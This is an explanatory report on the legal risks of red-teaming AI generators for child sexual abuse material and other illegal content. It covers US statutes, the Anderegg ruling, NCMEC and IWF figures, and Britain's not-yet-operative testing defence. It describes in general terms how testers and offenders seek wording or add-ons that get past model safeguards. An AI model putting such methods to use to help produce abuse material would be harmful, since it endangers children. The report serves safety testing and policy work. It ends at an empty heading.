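# Testing AI models for content that is illegal to create or harmful to view

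## Why can some AI outputs not be tested in the ordinary way?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find and fix its weaknesses. It usually relies on generative evaluation, in which a tester gives the model written requests, called prompts, and judges the model by inspecting what it produces. Developers test for most kinds of harmful output this way. The method is unsuitable for a few kinds because producing the output can be a crime or viewing it can harm the viewer. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case because both problems apply. The term mainly covers images and video, whether recorded with a camera, edited or generated with AI.

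A harmless example shows how the ordinary method works. Suppose a company does not want its image generator to put real firms' logos on imaginary products. A tester writes 500 requests for pictures of drink cans, some of them worded to make a logo more likely, and looks at all 500 results. Thirty show a real logo, which is a failure rate of 6 per cent, and the company uses those 30 examples to help it build a filter. The tester then runs the same requests with the filter in place and finds four logos.

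That test required making 30 bad pictures, storing them on a company computer and having a person look at them. This isn't a problem when the pictures show logos. If they were CSAM, the tester may have committed one offence by making each picture and another by keeping it, and a reviewer would have looked at 30 scenes of child abuse. Software could do some of the reviewing, but the pictures would still exist, and somebody would still have to check the software's results against them.

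A developer cannot avoid the problem just by keeping CSAM out of the training data. Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. They can combine two things they learned separately into an image that was not in their training data, which is called concept fusion, so a model trained without CSAM may still be able to produce it. Users can also change a model after release with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that specialises a generative model without retraining all of it. The developer's tests of the original model do not cover what it produces with other people's add-ons. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 35,000 such variants on public hosting sites that could produce non-consensual images of individuals.

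Companies find known abuse images mainly by matching hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a company recognise the file without looking at it. This method doesn't work on pictures that a model has just made, because it can only recognise files that somebody has already catalogued.

### What the law forbids

What a tester may lawfully do depends on the content and the country. Creating or possessing CSAM is illegal in most countries. In England and Wales, section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 applies to an indecent "photograph or pseudo-photograph" of a child, and Mai and colleagues explain that "pseudo-photograph" covers photorealistic AI images. Cartoons and other unrealistic pictures fall under a separate offence with a different threshold. Some legal definitions, but not all, include children who do not exist. Good intentions do not make a test lawful.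 The United States has no exemption for testers, and Britain's defence for them, in section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, is not yet in operation.

The law on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) varies much more. NCII is intimate imagery of an identifiable adult made or shared without their consent. Creating it is an offence in England and Wales under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 criminalises distribution but not creation or possession, although some states go further. Making a test image in London could therefore be a crime even if making the same image in California would not be a federal crime. Testers can also use adult volunteers who consent to appear in the images, which is impossible with CSAM because children cannot consent.

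Extreme pornography is a category of British law with no close American counterpart. Section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it an offence to possess a pornographic image that explicitly and realistically shows certain acts, such as one that threatens a person's life. A convincing generated image can qualify, because the test is whether a reasonable person would think the people shown were real. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state may not punish an adult merely for possessing obscene material at home. This protection does not extend to CSAM.

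Some countries make it a crime to possess terrorist material without a good reason. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the Act has listed journalism and academic research as examples. It does not mention company safety testers, but the examples are not exhaustive. The English courts have limited the offence to material of practical use. Attack instructions from a chatbot could therefore fall within it, but a propaganda film that only praises an attack would not, though spreading the film may break other laws.

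Realistic depictions of violence are mostly legal to generate. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to treat violence as a form of obscenity. A tester who asks a model for hundreds of pictures of mutilated bodies will usually break no law, but testing is limited by the psychological harm to the people who review them.

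### Four constraints on child-safety testing

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the American child-safety charity Thorn, groups the obstacles under four headings: data, evaluation, adversaries and welfare.

Most safety methods need examples of the content they are meant to prevent. A classifier, for instance, learns to recognise forbidden images from labelled ones. AI developers are generally not allowed to hold CSAM or train on it, and privacy laws restrict the use of even innocent data about children. Developers can obtain hashes of known material from a reporting hotline, a body authorised to receive and assess reports of CSAM. In certain cases they may also extract numerical features from material detected on their own platforms to train a detector. To work with anything closer to the images themselves, they need to partner with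 a hotline or the police.

Prompting a model for CSAM is illegal in the United States, and no standard dataset exists for scoring detectors because researchers could not lawfully obtain one. Hotlines are allowed to store CSAM and train detectors on it, but according to Kale and colleagues, they are not allowed to generate it, so they cannot directly test a generator. Law enforcement is allowed to do all of these things but may lack the budget or technical skill. Developers know the models best but are barred from testing them directly, and they report that they either test a lawful substitute or avoid such testing altogether.

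"Adversaries" refers to offenders who work together to get round safeguards, which developers describe publicly only in outline. Safeguards must also meet an unusually strict standard. Even four images of child abuse are illegal and may show a child whom somebody knows, whereas a filter that cuts stray logos from 30 to four has worked well enough. The same strictness applies to training data. Kale and colleagues consider it an open question whether removing 99.9 per cent of the CSAM from a dataset would stop a model from learning to produce it.

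The welfare constraint is that exposure to this material can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder, so any method that relies on many people looking at many outputs puts those people at risk. This is the only one of the four constraints that applies about as strongly to lawful violent content.

Other dangerous outputs are also restricted, but Kale and colleagues distinguish CSAM from them by comparing it with malware. Safety teams may lawfully write malicious code and train models on it, and leading AI companies actively build collections of such code to detect misuse. A developer worried about malware can therefore produce the bad output, study it, build a defence and test again, as the company in the logo example did. The law forbids producing CSAM, so developers cannot begin this process for it.

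The paper also sets out the opposing view, that child safety needs only stronger and more consistent use of existing methods, not new ones. Careful choice of training data, filtering, adversarial testing and monitoring after release are also the standard answers to disinformation and extremist content. The opposing view has considerable merit, because some of the problems Kale and colleagues describe could be addressed without a scientific advance. They report that simple text searches are enough to find "nudifying" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, yet efforts to delist or suppress such services are largely lacking. They also note that platforms hosting other people's models differ in how they enforce their own rules.

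But diligence does not make a forbidden test lawful, and Kale and colleagues seem to have the stronger case on evaluation. The malware comparison shows a difference in legal permission more than in technology. A legislature could remove part of that difference by authorising certain testers, and some would argue that this makes new techniques unnecessary. Kale and colleagues reply that policy and technical changes have to come together. The need to protect testers' welfare supports their position, since an authorised tester still has to look at the results or find a way to avoid looking at them.

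### How much material there is

The case for urgency is that AI-generated CSAM is rising steeply. The most recent count comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, whose analysts assess each image against the legal definition. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF counted 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts had recorded age and gender.

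The comparison with 2025 needs some care because AI-generated videos rose sharply that year. The hotline found 3,440 of them in 2025 and only 13 in 2024, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). Images and videos together rose 14 per cent to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the categories stayed the same, still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,500 in 2025. The 2026 figure would then be a jump from a low point, though its annual rate of about 12,600 is still far above the 2024 level. All these counts also depend on how hard the analysts looked.

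American figures are much larger and measure something looser. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of suspected exploitation from companies and the public through a system called the CyberTipline. Its published totals for reports with some link to generative AI appear to contradict one another:

| Period | AI-related reports | What the figure includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
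| 2023 | 4,700 | Full year |
| January to June 2024 | 6,835 | Half a year |
| 2024 | 67,000 | Full year |
| January to June 2025 | 440,419 | Half a year, with Amazon's reports |
| 2025, first version | 1.5 million | Full year, with 1.1 million reports from Amazon |
| 2025, apparently revised | More than 400,000 | Full year, apparently without those 1.1 million |

The half-year figures come from NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* and one version of its web page *Generative AI (GAI)* both give 1.5 million reports for the whole of 2025. More than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon AI Services and concerned suspected CSAM in training data, so they do not measure what models generate. What looks like a later version of the web page puts the 2025 total at more than 400,000. NCMEC does not explain the change there, but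 subtracting Amazon's reports gives that result.

Some of the confusion has reached the research literature. Kale and colleagues compare the 440,000 reports of early 2025 with 7,000 for "2023-2024", but the smaller number covers only the first half of 2024. The two full years add up to about 71,700. Kale and colleagues also describe the 440,000 as reports of AI-generated material, although about 380,000 came from Amazon and, as Stanford CIS noted, none of those concerned AI-generated images. The growth reported in the press also depends on which total is used. Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026) compares 4,700 with 400,000. Using 1.5 million instead of 400,000 would give a rise of nearly 32,000 per cent.

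Even the lower total does not show how many images were generated by AI. About half of the 400,000 reports contain too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone used AI. In about 182,000, offenders possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM, according to the NCMEC report for 2025. That number matches the sum of three categories on the web page. By far the largest, with more than 145,000 reports, covers users who put a CSAM file through an AI tool without a text prompt. Only about 7,000 reports are categorized as users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM.

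A firmer figure comes from NCMEC's own staff, who labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that reported the files had marked just over 11,000 of them as AI-generated. Over the same three years, NCMEC counted more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

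## What would a tester risk under United States law?

A tester who deliberately gets a model to produce an obscene sexual picture of a child could face at least five years in federal prison. The law has no exception for a child who does not exist, a picture the tester deleted afterwards, or a test meant to make the model safer. Honest testers seem unlikely to be charged, but that depends mainly on prosecutors' restraint.

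The two most relevant laws for a tester are sections 2252A and 1466A of Title 18, the federal criminal code. Section 2252A covers "child pornography", the older legal term for CSAM, and section 1466A covers obscene depictions of children. They punish different acts and rest on different constitutional grounds, so a tester's legal risk depends on both what the picture looks like and what the tester did.

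### Which pictures are illegal

Section 2252A of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute, solicit or possess child pornography, or to open it online to view it. For a first offence, receiving or distributing it carries 5 to 20 years in prison. Possession has no minimum sentence and a maximum of 10 years, or 20 if the child is under 12 or has not reached puberty.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, in section 2256(8), defines three kinds of child pornography. One is material whose production involved a real child in sexually explicit conduct. The other two can cover AI images of events that never happened.

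A picture counts if someone created or altered it so that an identifiable child appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The child must be recognisable as an actual person, for instance by the face or an unusual birthmark, but prosecutors do not have to prove who the child is. A tester who uploads a real child's photograph to an editing tool, to test whether it will produce a sexual image, risks making such a picture. The same is true of a childhood photograph of someone who is now an adult.

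A computer-generated picture also counts if it is "indistinguishable" from one of a real child, meaning that an ordinary person would believe it showed an actual child. This part of the definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Defendants can avoid conviction for receiving or possessing such a picture by proving that nobody used an actual child to produce it. They must announce this defence at least 14 days before trial and outline any expert evidence. The defence is not available when the picture shows an identifiable child.

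That defence is harder to assess for AI images because the model may have been trained on photographs of real children. The statute does not make clear whether training a model on a child's photograph counts as using that child to produce the model's later output. Pfefferkorn (2024) argues in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the Constitution does not protect AI images if the model's training data included actual abuse imagery. A tester who downloads someone else's model usually cannot inspect its training data, so they may not know whether the defence is available.

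Section 1466A of the U.S. Code's Title 18, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The law covers cartoons and drawings, and the minor need not exist. Producing, distributing or receiving such a depiction carries 5 to 20 years in prison, while possessing one carries the same maximum sentences as under section 2252A.

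Courts decide what is obscene with a test from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. As Mai and colleagues point out, this requires a judgement about context that cannot be made from the image alone. A developer therefore cannot rely on an obscenity detector to keep testers within the law. However, Pfefferkorn expects many if not most sexually explicit works showing children to be both CSAM and obscene, so in practice there may be little doubt about most of what a child-safety tester would try to elicit.

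The table sets out how the two sections apply. A single picture can fall into more than one row.

| Picture | Making it | Possessing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows an identifiable real child | Crime under 2252A if the maker intends to distribute it, with up to 15 years | Crime under 2252A |
| Looks like a real child, but is neither identifiable nor obscene | Generally no crime under these two sections | Crime under 2252A, with a defence if nobody used an actual child |
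| Obscene, whether realistic or drawn | Crime under 1466A, with 5 to 20 years | Crime under 1466A, except in some homes after *Anderegg* |
| Drawing of an imaginary child that is not obscene | Generally no crime | Generally no crime |

A second branch of section 1466A covers certain graphic images that lack serious value, even if they do not meet the full obscenity test. Pfefferkorn reports that prosecutors almost never use this branch.

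A tester who works offline is still subject to federal law. Both sections require some link to interstate or foreign commerce, but a weak link is enough. In *Anderegg*, prosecutors planned to prove the link by showing that the defendant's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the model from the internet.

### Why imaginary children have a different legal status

The US Supreme Court treats CSAM and obscenity as separate exceptions to the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it allowed states to ban sexual material made with real children even if the material was not obscene, because the children suffer when someone makes the pictures and again when the pictures circulate. Courts judge obscenity only by the character of the work, regardless of any such harm.

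In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer images made without a child. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The majority reasoned that a picture involving no child "records no crime", so the *Ferber* argument could not justify banning it.

The Court also rejected the government's other arguments. The government argued that offenders might use the images to groom children, but the Court said the state cannot ban material for adults because children might see it. The government also argued that the images might encourage abuse, but it had shown only a remote connection. It claimed that a ban might help to destroy the market for real abuse images, but the Court thought offenders would be unlikely to risk abusing children if computer images were just as good. Finally, the government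 argued that realistic fakes would make it hard to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech to reach unlawful speech.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. It replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and created section 1466A as a fallback, since obscenity has no constitutional protection whether or not a real child is involved. Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see a meaningful difference between the old wording and the new. Senators Leahy, Biden and Feingold warned at the time that the new definition might be unconstitutional too. As of early 2024 no court had ruled on the question, possibly because computer images had never been realistic enough for it to arise.

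The "indistinguishable" clause closely describes the images that testers of photorealistic generators are likely to produce, but it may not survive a legal challenge where no real child is involved. Section 1466A is more likely to survive, although prosecutors have used it much less. Pfefferkorn's search in December 2023 found 7,475 court decisions citing section 2252A and 138 citing section 1466A. She suggests that prosecutors may use section 1466A less because obscenity is hard to prove.

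### What *Anderegg* changed

Section 1466A is also the law at issue in the most important AI case so far, *United States v. Anderegg*. According to Lee (2026), in October 2023 Meta reported suspected AI-generated CSAM that an Instagram user had sent to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI. They allege that he used an image generator on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of young children. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a child under 16. They conceded that the images did not show real children.

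The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed on 25 August 2026. It relied on the protection that *Stanley v. Georgia* gives to obscene material kept at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which concerned pictures of real children, created the exception to that protection for CSAM.

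Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the court's reasoning in full. The court first considered whether *Stanley* applied. The government argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene pictures of adults, and that it did not apply to Anderegg's case because of the interstate link. The judges rejected both arguments because *Stanley* was based on the privacy of the home, and the films in that case had almost certainly crossed state lines too.

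The government then argued that the need to protect children justified an exception, as it had in *Osborne*. The Supreme Court's 2002 decision had left room for the government to show a much stronger link between virtual images and abuse, but the judges found that the government had mostly repeated the arguments rejected in that decision. They expressed misgivings about applying such an old precedent to modern image generators but said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

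The ruling helps testers very little. It concerns one man's possession, at home, of obscene images that show no real child. A company's office is not a home, and *Stanley* gives nobody a right to receive obscene material or send it across state lines. Most importantly, the production charge remains. The appeal did not concern it, so the court did not decide whether the Constitution protects someone who makes such an image at home. For now, a freelance tester in Chicago might have a right to keep such an image at home but could still be prosecuted for making it.

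This limited protection for virtual images may not last, since a new Supreme Court decision could as easily reduce it as confirm it. Two of the three judges, Lee and Kolar, added an opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. They mentioned research that found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset, and suggested that AI generation might increase the demand for real abuse images to train on. That would revive the concern about the market for such images, which decided *Osborne*. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

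### Is all generation illegal?

Technical papers seem to conflict in how they describe the law. Kale and colleagues treat prompting a model for CSAM as illegal in the United States. Mai and colleagues list federal law as covering the creation of CSAM but only partly covering its possession. According to their note, possessing AI-generated material is an offence if it shows an identifiable real child, is indistinguishable from a real child or is obscene.

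The statement by Kale and colleagues works as a rule for developers. A child-safety tester checks whether a model will make explicit, usually realistic images, and a tester who gets one has probably produced something obscene. But not every sexual image of an imaginary child is illegal to generate. *Free Speech Coalition* protects some, most clearly drawings that are not obscene.

The "partial" label for possession is accurate, though *Anderegg* has since narrowed the coverage slightly within the Seventh Circuit. The unqualified "yes" for creation needs qualifying. Mai and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that purely synthetic images are protected unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child, and that limit applies to creation as well as possession. Section 2252A also punishes possession of a realistic image that is not obscene and shows nobody identifiable, but it has no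 general offence of making one. That gap does little to protect a tester, who will normally possess the image as soon as the model has made it.

### A tester who asks for illegal images

Suppose a contractor sends an image generator 200 requests for sexual pictures of children. The model refuses 198 times and produces two obscene pictures. She deletes both within a minute and writes to the developer about the fault.

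Section 1466A punishes anyone who "knowingly produces" such pictures. The tester knew what she was asking for, and her reason for asking is not part of the offence. She might argue that the test had serious scientific value, which would defeat an obscenity charge. That argument looks weak, because the *Miller* test concerns the value of the work itself, and a researcher's request does not make a picture scientific. If another company hosted the model, prosecutors could also argue that she received the pictures over the internet, which carries the same five-year minimum.

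Both sections provide a defence for someone who had fewer than three illegal images and who promptly and in good faith either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to the police and gave the police access to them. The contractor may qualify for this defence if prosecutors charge her with possession. It does not apply to producing or receiving the images, so she would still face the more serious charges.

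The contractor could also be prosecuted for the 198 requests that the model refused. Under both sections, an attempt carries the same penalties as the completed crime. Federal courts generally require an intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, and a carefully worded request might count as that step. She could say that she hoped the model would refuse. This would be more convincing if she had sent a few plain requests than if she had spent a week looking for wording that got past the safeguards. A tester who does the latter is trying to obtain the picture, whatever she plans to do with it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a test was lawful because its model refused.

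Section 2252A also prohibits soliciting obscene images of children, and its defence for pictures made without an actual child does not cover that offence. The wording most naturally describes messages between people, and it leaves open whether someone can solicit material from a machine.

### A tester who gets one by accident

Another tester is checking whether a generator produces nude images nobody asked for. He requests pictures of people on a beach, and one result is a sexual image of someone who looks about 14. A production charge should fail because he did not knowingly produce the image. His legal risk begins when he recognises what the image is, because from then on he knowingly possesses it.

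The defence for fewer than three images seems to fit the tester, but its conditions conflict with normal testing practice. He may not keep a copy or let anyone except the police see the picture, so he cannot attach it to a bug report or ask a colleague whether the person looks under 18. A second opinion would often be useful, because an invented person has no real age and the law depends on how old the figure appears. The limit of two images is also low for this work. A generator that returns four pictures for each request could exceed it with one click, and an automated test that saves thousands of results could do so before anyone looked at them. He could still argue that he did not know what was in the unopened files.

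### A tester who works only with text

Testing a chatbot for written sexual content about children is much safer under these two sections, because both cover only visual depictions. A tester can ask a model for grooming advice or an abusive story and read the answer without committing an offence under either section. Words alone can still be obscene under general obscenity law, because the *Miller* test covers works that describe sexual conduct as well as those that show it. Distributing the results would be riskier than reading them privately.

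A tester who works with text may still produce something the law treats as an image. The definitions include computer data "capable of conversion into a visual image". If a chatbot answers with code that draws a picture, or passes the request to an image generator, the tester may have produced a visual depiction without meaning to. A written request to an image model is not a text-only test, since the result is an image.

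Mai and colleagues discuss whether the same phrase, data convertible into images, might also cover a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The comparison with a compressed image file is uncertain, because such a file corresponds exactly to the pictures inside it, while weights contain a learned function that can produce many different pictures. If a court accepted the comparison, a researcher could be at risk for storing an abusive model without ever running it.

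### Duties to report and preserve

Under section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company that runs an online service must also report apparent child sexual exploitation to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. An independent researcher who doesn't run such a service does not have this duty.

After submitting a report, the company must also preserve the reported material for a year, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the current law. It must store the material securely and limit access to it. Companies do not have to scan their services for CSAM, but they can be fined for knowingly failing to make a required report. The maximum fine for a first offence is $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. For repeat offences, the maximum for the larger services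 is $1 million.

Preserving evidence of abuse could look like illegal possession, so section 2258B of the U.S. Code protects providers and their staff from criminal charges and civil claims that arise from reporting and preservation. They lose this protection if they commit intentional misconduct or act for a purpose unrelated to those duties. Providers must also give as few employees as possible access to the material.

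For a company that tests its own model, these rules protect what it does after finding an image, but not the act of making it. If an employee prompts for CSAM and gets it, the company may have to report the result, and the report would describe a possible crime by its own employee. It is also unclear how the duties apply to internal tests, because Congress designed them for material that users put on a service. A tester who produces an image by accident could delete it at once if he were acting for himself, but if his employer has reported it, someone there must keep a copy for a year. A company needs to decide in advance who will handle such a file, because an employee who keeps it for research has no clear protection.

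### How likely is a prosecution?

Recent defendants have not resembled safety testers. Anderegg allegedly sent his images to a child. In June 2026 a jury in Springfield convicted a man who had received CSAM showing real children and had used an AI website to depict celebrities as abused minors, according to the Justice Department (2026). These cases suggest that prosecutors look for sexual interest in children, contact with a child or possession of real abuse images, but a few cases cannot establish that no honest tester has ever faced charges.

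Prosecutors have also used the obscenity statute against material far less realistic than AI images. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), officers searching a man's computer found three sexual anime images involving boys. His lawyers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction over a drawn cartoon that showed no real person. When the Justice Department announced Anderegg's arrest in 2024, its second most senior official said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". None of this was aimed at testers, but it doesn't reassure them.

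Prosecutors are probably very unlikely to charge an employee who ran a documented safety test and destroyed the results. A jury might sympathise with the defendant, and the case would discourage work that the government has reason to want. But nobody can rely on this, because a prosecutor's restraint is not a legal right and a new administration can change the policy. Federal prosecutors also cannot prevent a state from bringing charges. Tennessee, for instance, makes it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed for creating CSAM, as Mai and colleagues report, so a researcher there could be at risk just for downloading an abusive add-on to study it. Section 2252A also lets anyone harmed by a violation of either statute sue for damages, and a real child whose likeness appeared in a test image would have an obvious claim.

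This uncertainty already affects what people test. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) quotes Pfefferkorn's description of testers working "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limits. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his team would like to do more red-teaming but holds back because it cannot tell which parts of the work are legally risky.

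Rust-Smith's account supports Pfefferkorn's argument about deterrence better than a count of prosecutions could, because if the threat of prosecution stops careful organisations from running tests, there will be few testers to prosecute. A low number of cases would therefore be weak evidence of how much useful work the law prevents. Some of the caution may be excessive, particularly for text, where the two main statutes do not apply. It seems justified for deliberate attempts to generate explicit images, given the five-year minimum sentence. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but those exemptions do not protect against a federal charge.

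## How does Britain's defence for authorised testers work?

Britain's technology testing defence is meant to let government-approved organisations try to make an AI model produce illegal sexual content without committing a crime. Nobody can use it yet, because Parliament has given ministers the power to create the defence through regulations but they do not appear to have made any. A British tester who deliberately generates CSAM still risks prosecution.

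### The offences a tester would commit

In England and Wales, most tests of an image generator would come under section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978, under which it is an offence to make, show or distribute an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, or to possess one with a view to distributing it. Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 covers simple possession. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) defines a pseudo-photograph as an image that "appears to be a photograph", so a British tester cannot rely on the American distinction between real and imaginary children. A picture can be illegal even if it shows no sexual act, as Mai and colleagues include photorealistic erotic poses among indecent images.

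Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it a separate offence to possess "prohibited images" of children, which include cartoons and other unrealistic pictures. A tester who generates such an image on her own computer will normally also possess it.

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which was not yet in force in August 2026, will criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence will be five years. A "thing" can be a program, a data file or an online service, so a LoRA, an add-on that specialises an ordinary generator in abuse images, would count. The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, and Mai and colleagues read it as covering tools intended for CSAM, not tools merely capable of producing it. A developer's general-purpose model should therefore fall outside the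 offence. But a researcher who downloads an abusive add-on to study it would possess an illegal tool, and one who retrains a model to see how easily an offender could do so might be making one.

The new offence has a defence for people who prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The 1978 Act has a similar defence for making an image, but only if making it was necessary for that purpose. A safety tester could try to rely on these defences, but would have to persuade a court afterwards that a product test qualified. The Home Office does not treat these defences as enough. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, it described companies as either legally blocked from this testing or facing significant legal risk.

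Text is also riskier for testers in Britain than under the two main American statutes. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 prohibits possession of any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. If a tester asks a chatbot for grooming advice and saves the answer, the file could be such an item. Section 75 of the 2026 Act will extend this offence to advice on creating abuse images, but it was also not yet in force in August.

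### What section 111 permits

Section 111 allows the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to make regulations that provide defences for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test. A tester is therefore protected only if the regulations provide a defence and she has been authorised. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Ministers can then choose testers and set their conditions without going back to Parliament, because the Home Office regards authorisation as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

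The Act sets no qualifications for testers. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the press release announcing the plan, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates. Ministers could also authorise people in the Home Office or another department.

The definition of testing is fairly broad. It covers anything done "in the course of, or in connection with" testing a technology for either of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, as when an analyst examines an add-on found on an offender's computer. The second is to find out whether an ordinary product could be misused to create such material. The section refers to technology in general, so it is not limited to image generators or to AI.

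Both purposes concern what a technology can create, which may limit what testers can do with the results. Checking whether a generator's own filter works should qualify, since the filter affects what users can create. Generating thousands of abuse images to train a separate detector looks harder to justify as "testing". Regulations could clarify what qualifies, but they cannot widen the Act's definition.

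Section 112 lists the offences for which regulations may provide a defence. The table shows the list for England and Wales.

| What the tester produces or holds | Acts the defence could cover | Provision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images of child abuse that look like photographs | Making, showing, distributing, possessing | Protection of Children Act 1978, s. 1; Criminal Justice Act 1988, s. 160 |
| Cartoons and other unrealistic images of child abuse | Possessing | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, s. 62 |
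| Tools made or adapted to create child abuse images | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Sexual Offences Act 2003, s. 46A (inserted by s. 72 of the 2026 Act) |
| Advice on abusing children, including grooming advice | Possessing | Serious Crime Act 2015, s. 69 |
| NCII | Creating, requesting, sharing | Sexual Offences Act 2003, ss. 66B, 66E and 66F |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, s. 63 |
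| Pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation | Possessing, publishing | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, s. 67A |
| Other obscene or indecent material | Publishing, or sending over a public network | Obscene Publications Act 1959, s. 2; Communications Act 2003, s. 127 |

The list has a gap for NCII. Mai and colleagues report that the 2026 Act also creates an offence for tools that generate fake intimate images of adults, in section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 112 lists the equivalent offence for child abuse tools but not section 66I. Regulations could therefore protect a tester who uses an ordinary image editor to make a fake nude, but not one who possesses a purpose-built "nudifying" model, unless section 66I has a defence that covers them. The list also omits two other new pornography offences, one on sex between relatives and one on sexual activity with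 someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. These omissions matter less because both offences have a defence for anyone with a legitimate reason to possess the image.

Ministers can close such gaps by amending the list, again with the approval of both Houses. The Home Office asked for this power partly in case later legislation mistakenly left the list out of date.

The lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland differ because much of the criminal law there is devolved. The Scottish list covers disclosing intimate images or threatening to disclose them, but not creating them. The Northern Irish list has no intimate-image offence. None of the lists includes terrorist material, so someone testing a chatbot for attack instructions must still rely on the "reasonable excuse" defence in the Terrorism Act.

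A smaller problem is that requests the model refuses might still count as attempted offences. Section 112 lists only completed offences, whereas section 102 of the same Act, on deleting intimate images, expressly includes attempts and similar offences. A court would probably not convict someone of attempting something she had permission to do, but the regulations could remove the doubt.

### Conditions and retained material

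Regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation or let the Secretary of State decide them case by case. They may also allow ministers to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and to charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. Regulations could also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The Home Office wanted that option for authorised testers who substantially fail to comply with safety conditions, though it was also exploring alternatives.

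The conditions are still unknown. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who introduced the defence in the House of Lords, promised rigorous oversight and "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes a group that would work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting researchers who might find the testing distressing.

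The Act also does not settle what happens to the illegal images after a test. Possession is on the list of offences, and storing results plausibly counts as done "in connection with" a test, so regulations could allow a tester to keep the images. But section 111 contains no rule on how long she may keep them, who else may see them, or whether she must delete them, report them or pass hashes to a hotline. A short deletion period would reduce the risk of a leak but make the test harder to check, since nobody could later confirm that the images she counted as illegal were illegal.

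The regulations also need to settle whether a breach removes the defence. Suppose an authorised tester keeps an image for 40 days when her limit is 30. If the defence depends on full compliance, she may be guilty of possessing CSAM from day 31. If it does not, she might face only a fine. Requiring full compliance would deter careful organisations, because a clerical mistake could make an employee a sex offender. A fine alone might be too lenient for a tester who abuses the permission. The Home Office's interest in a fine suggests that, for at least some breaches, it wanted a milder penalty than the underlying offences carry.

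### How the defence grew

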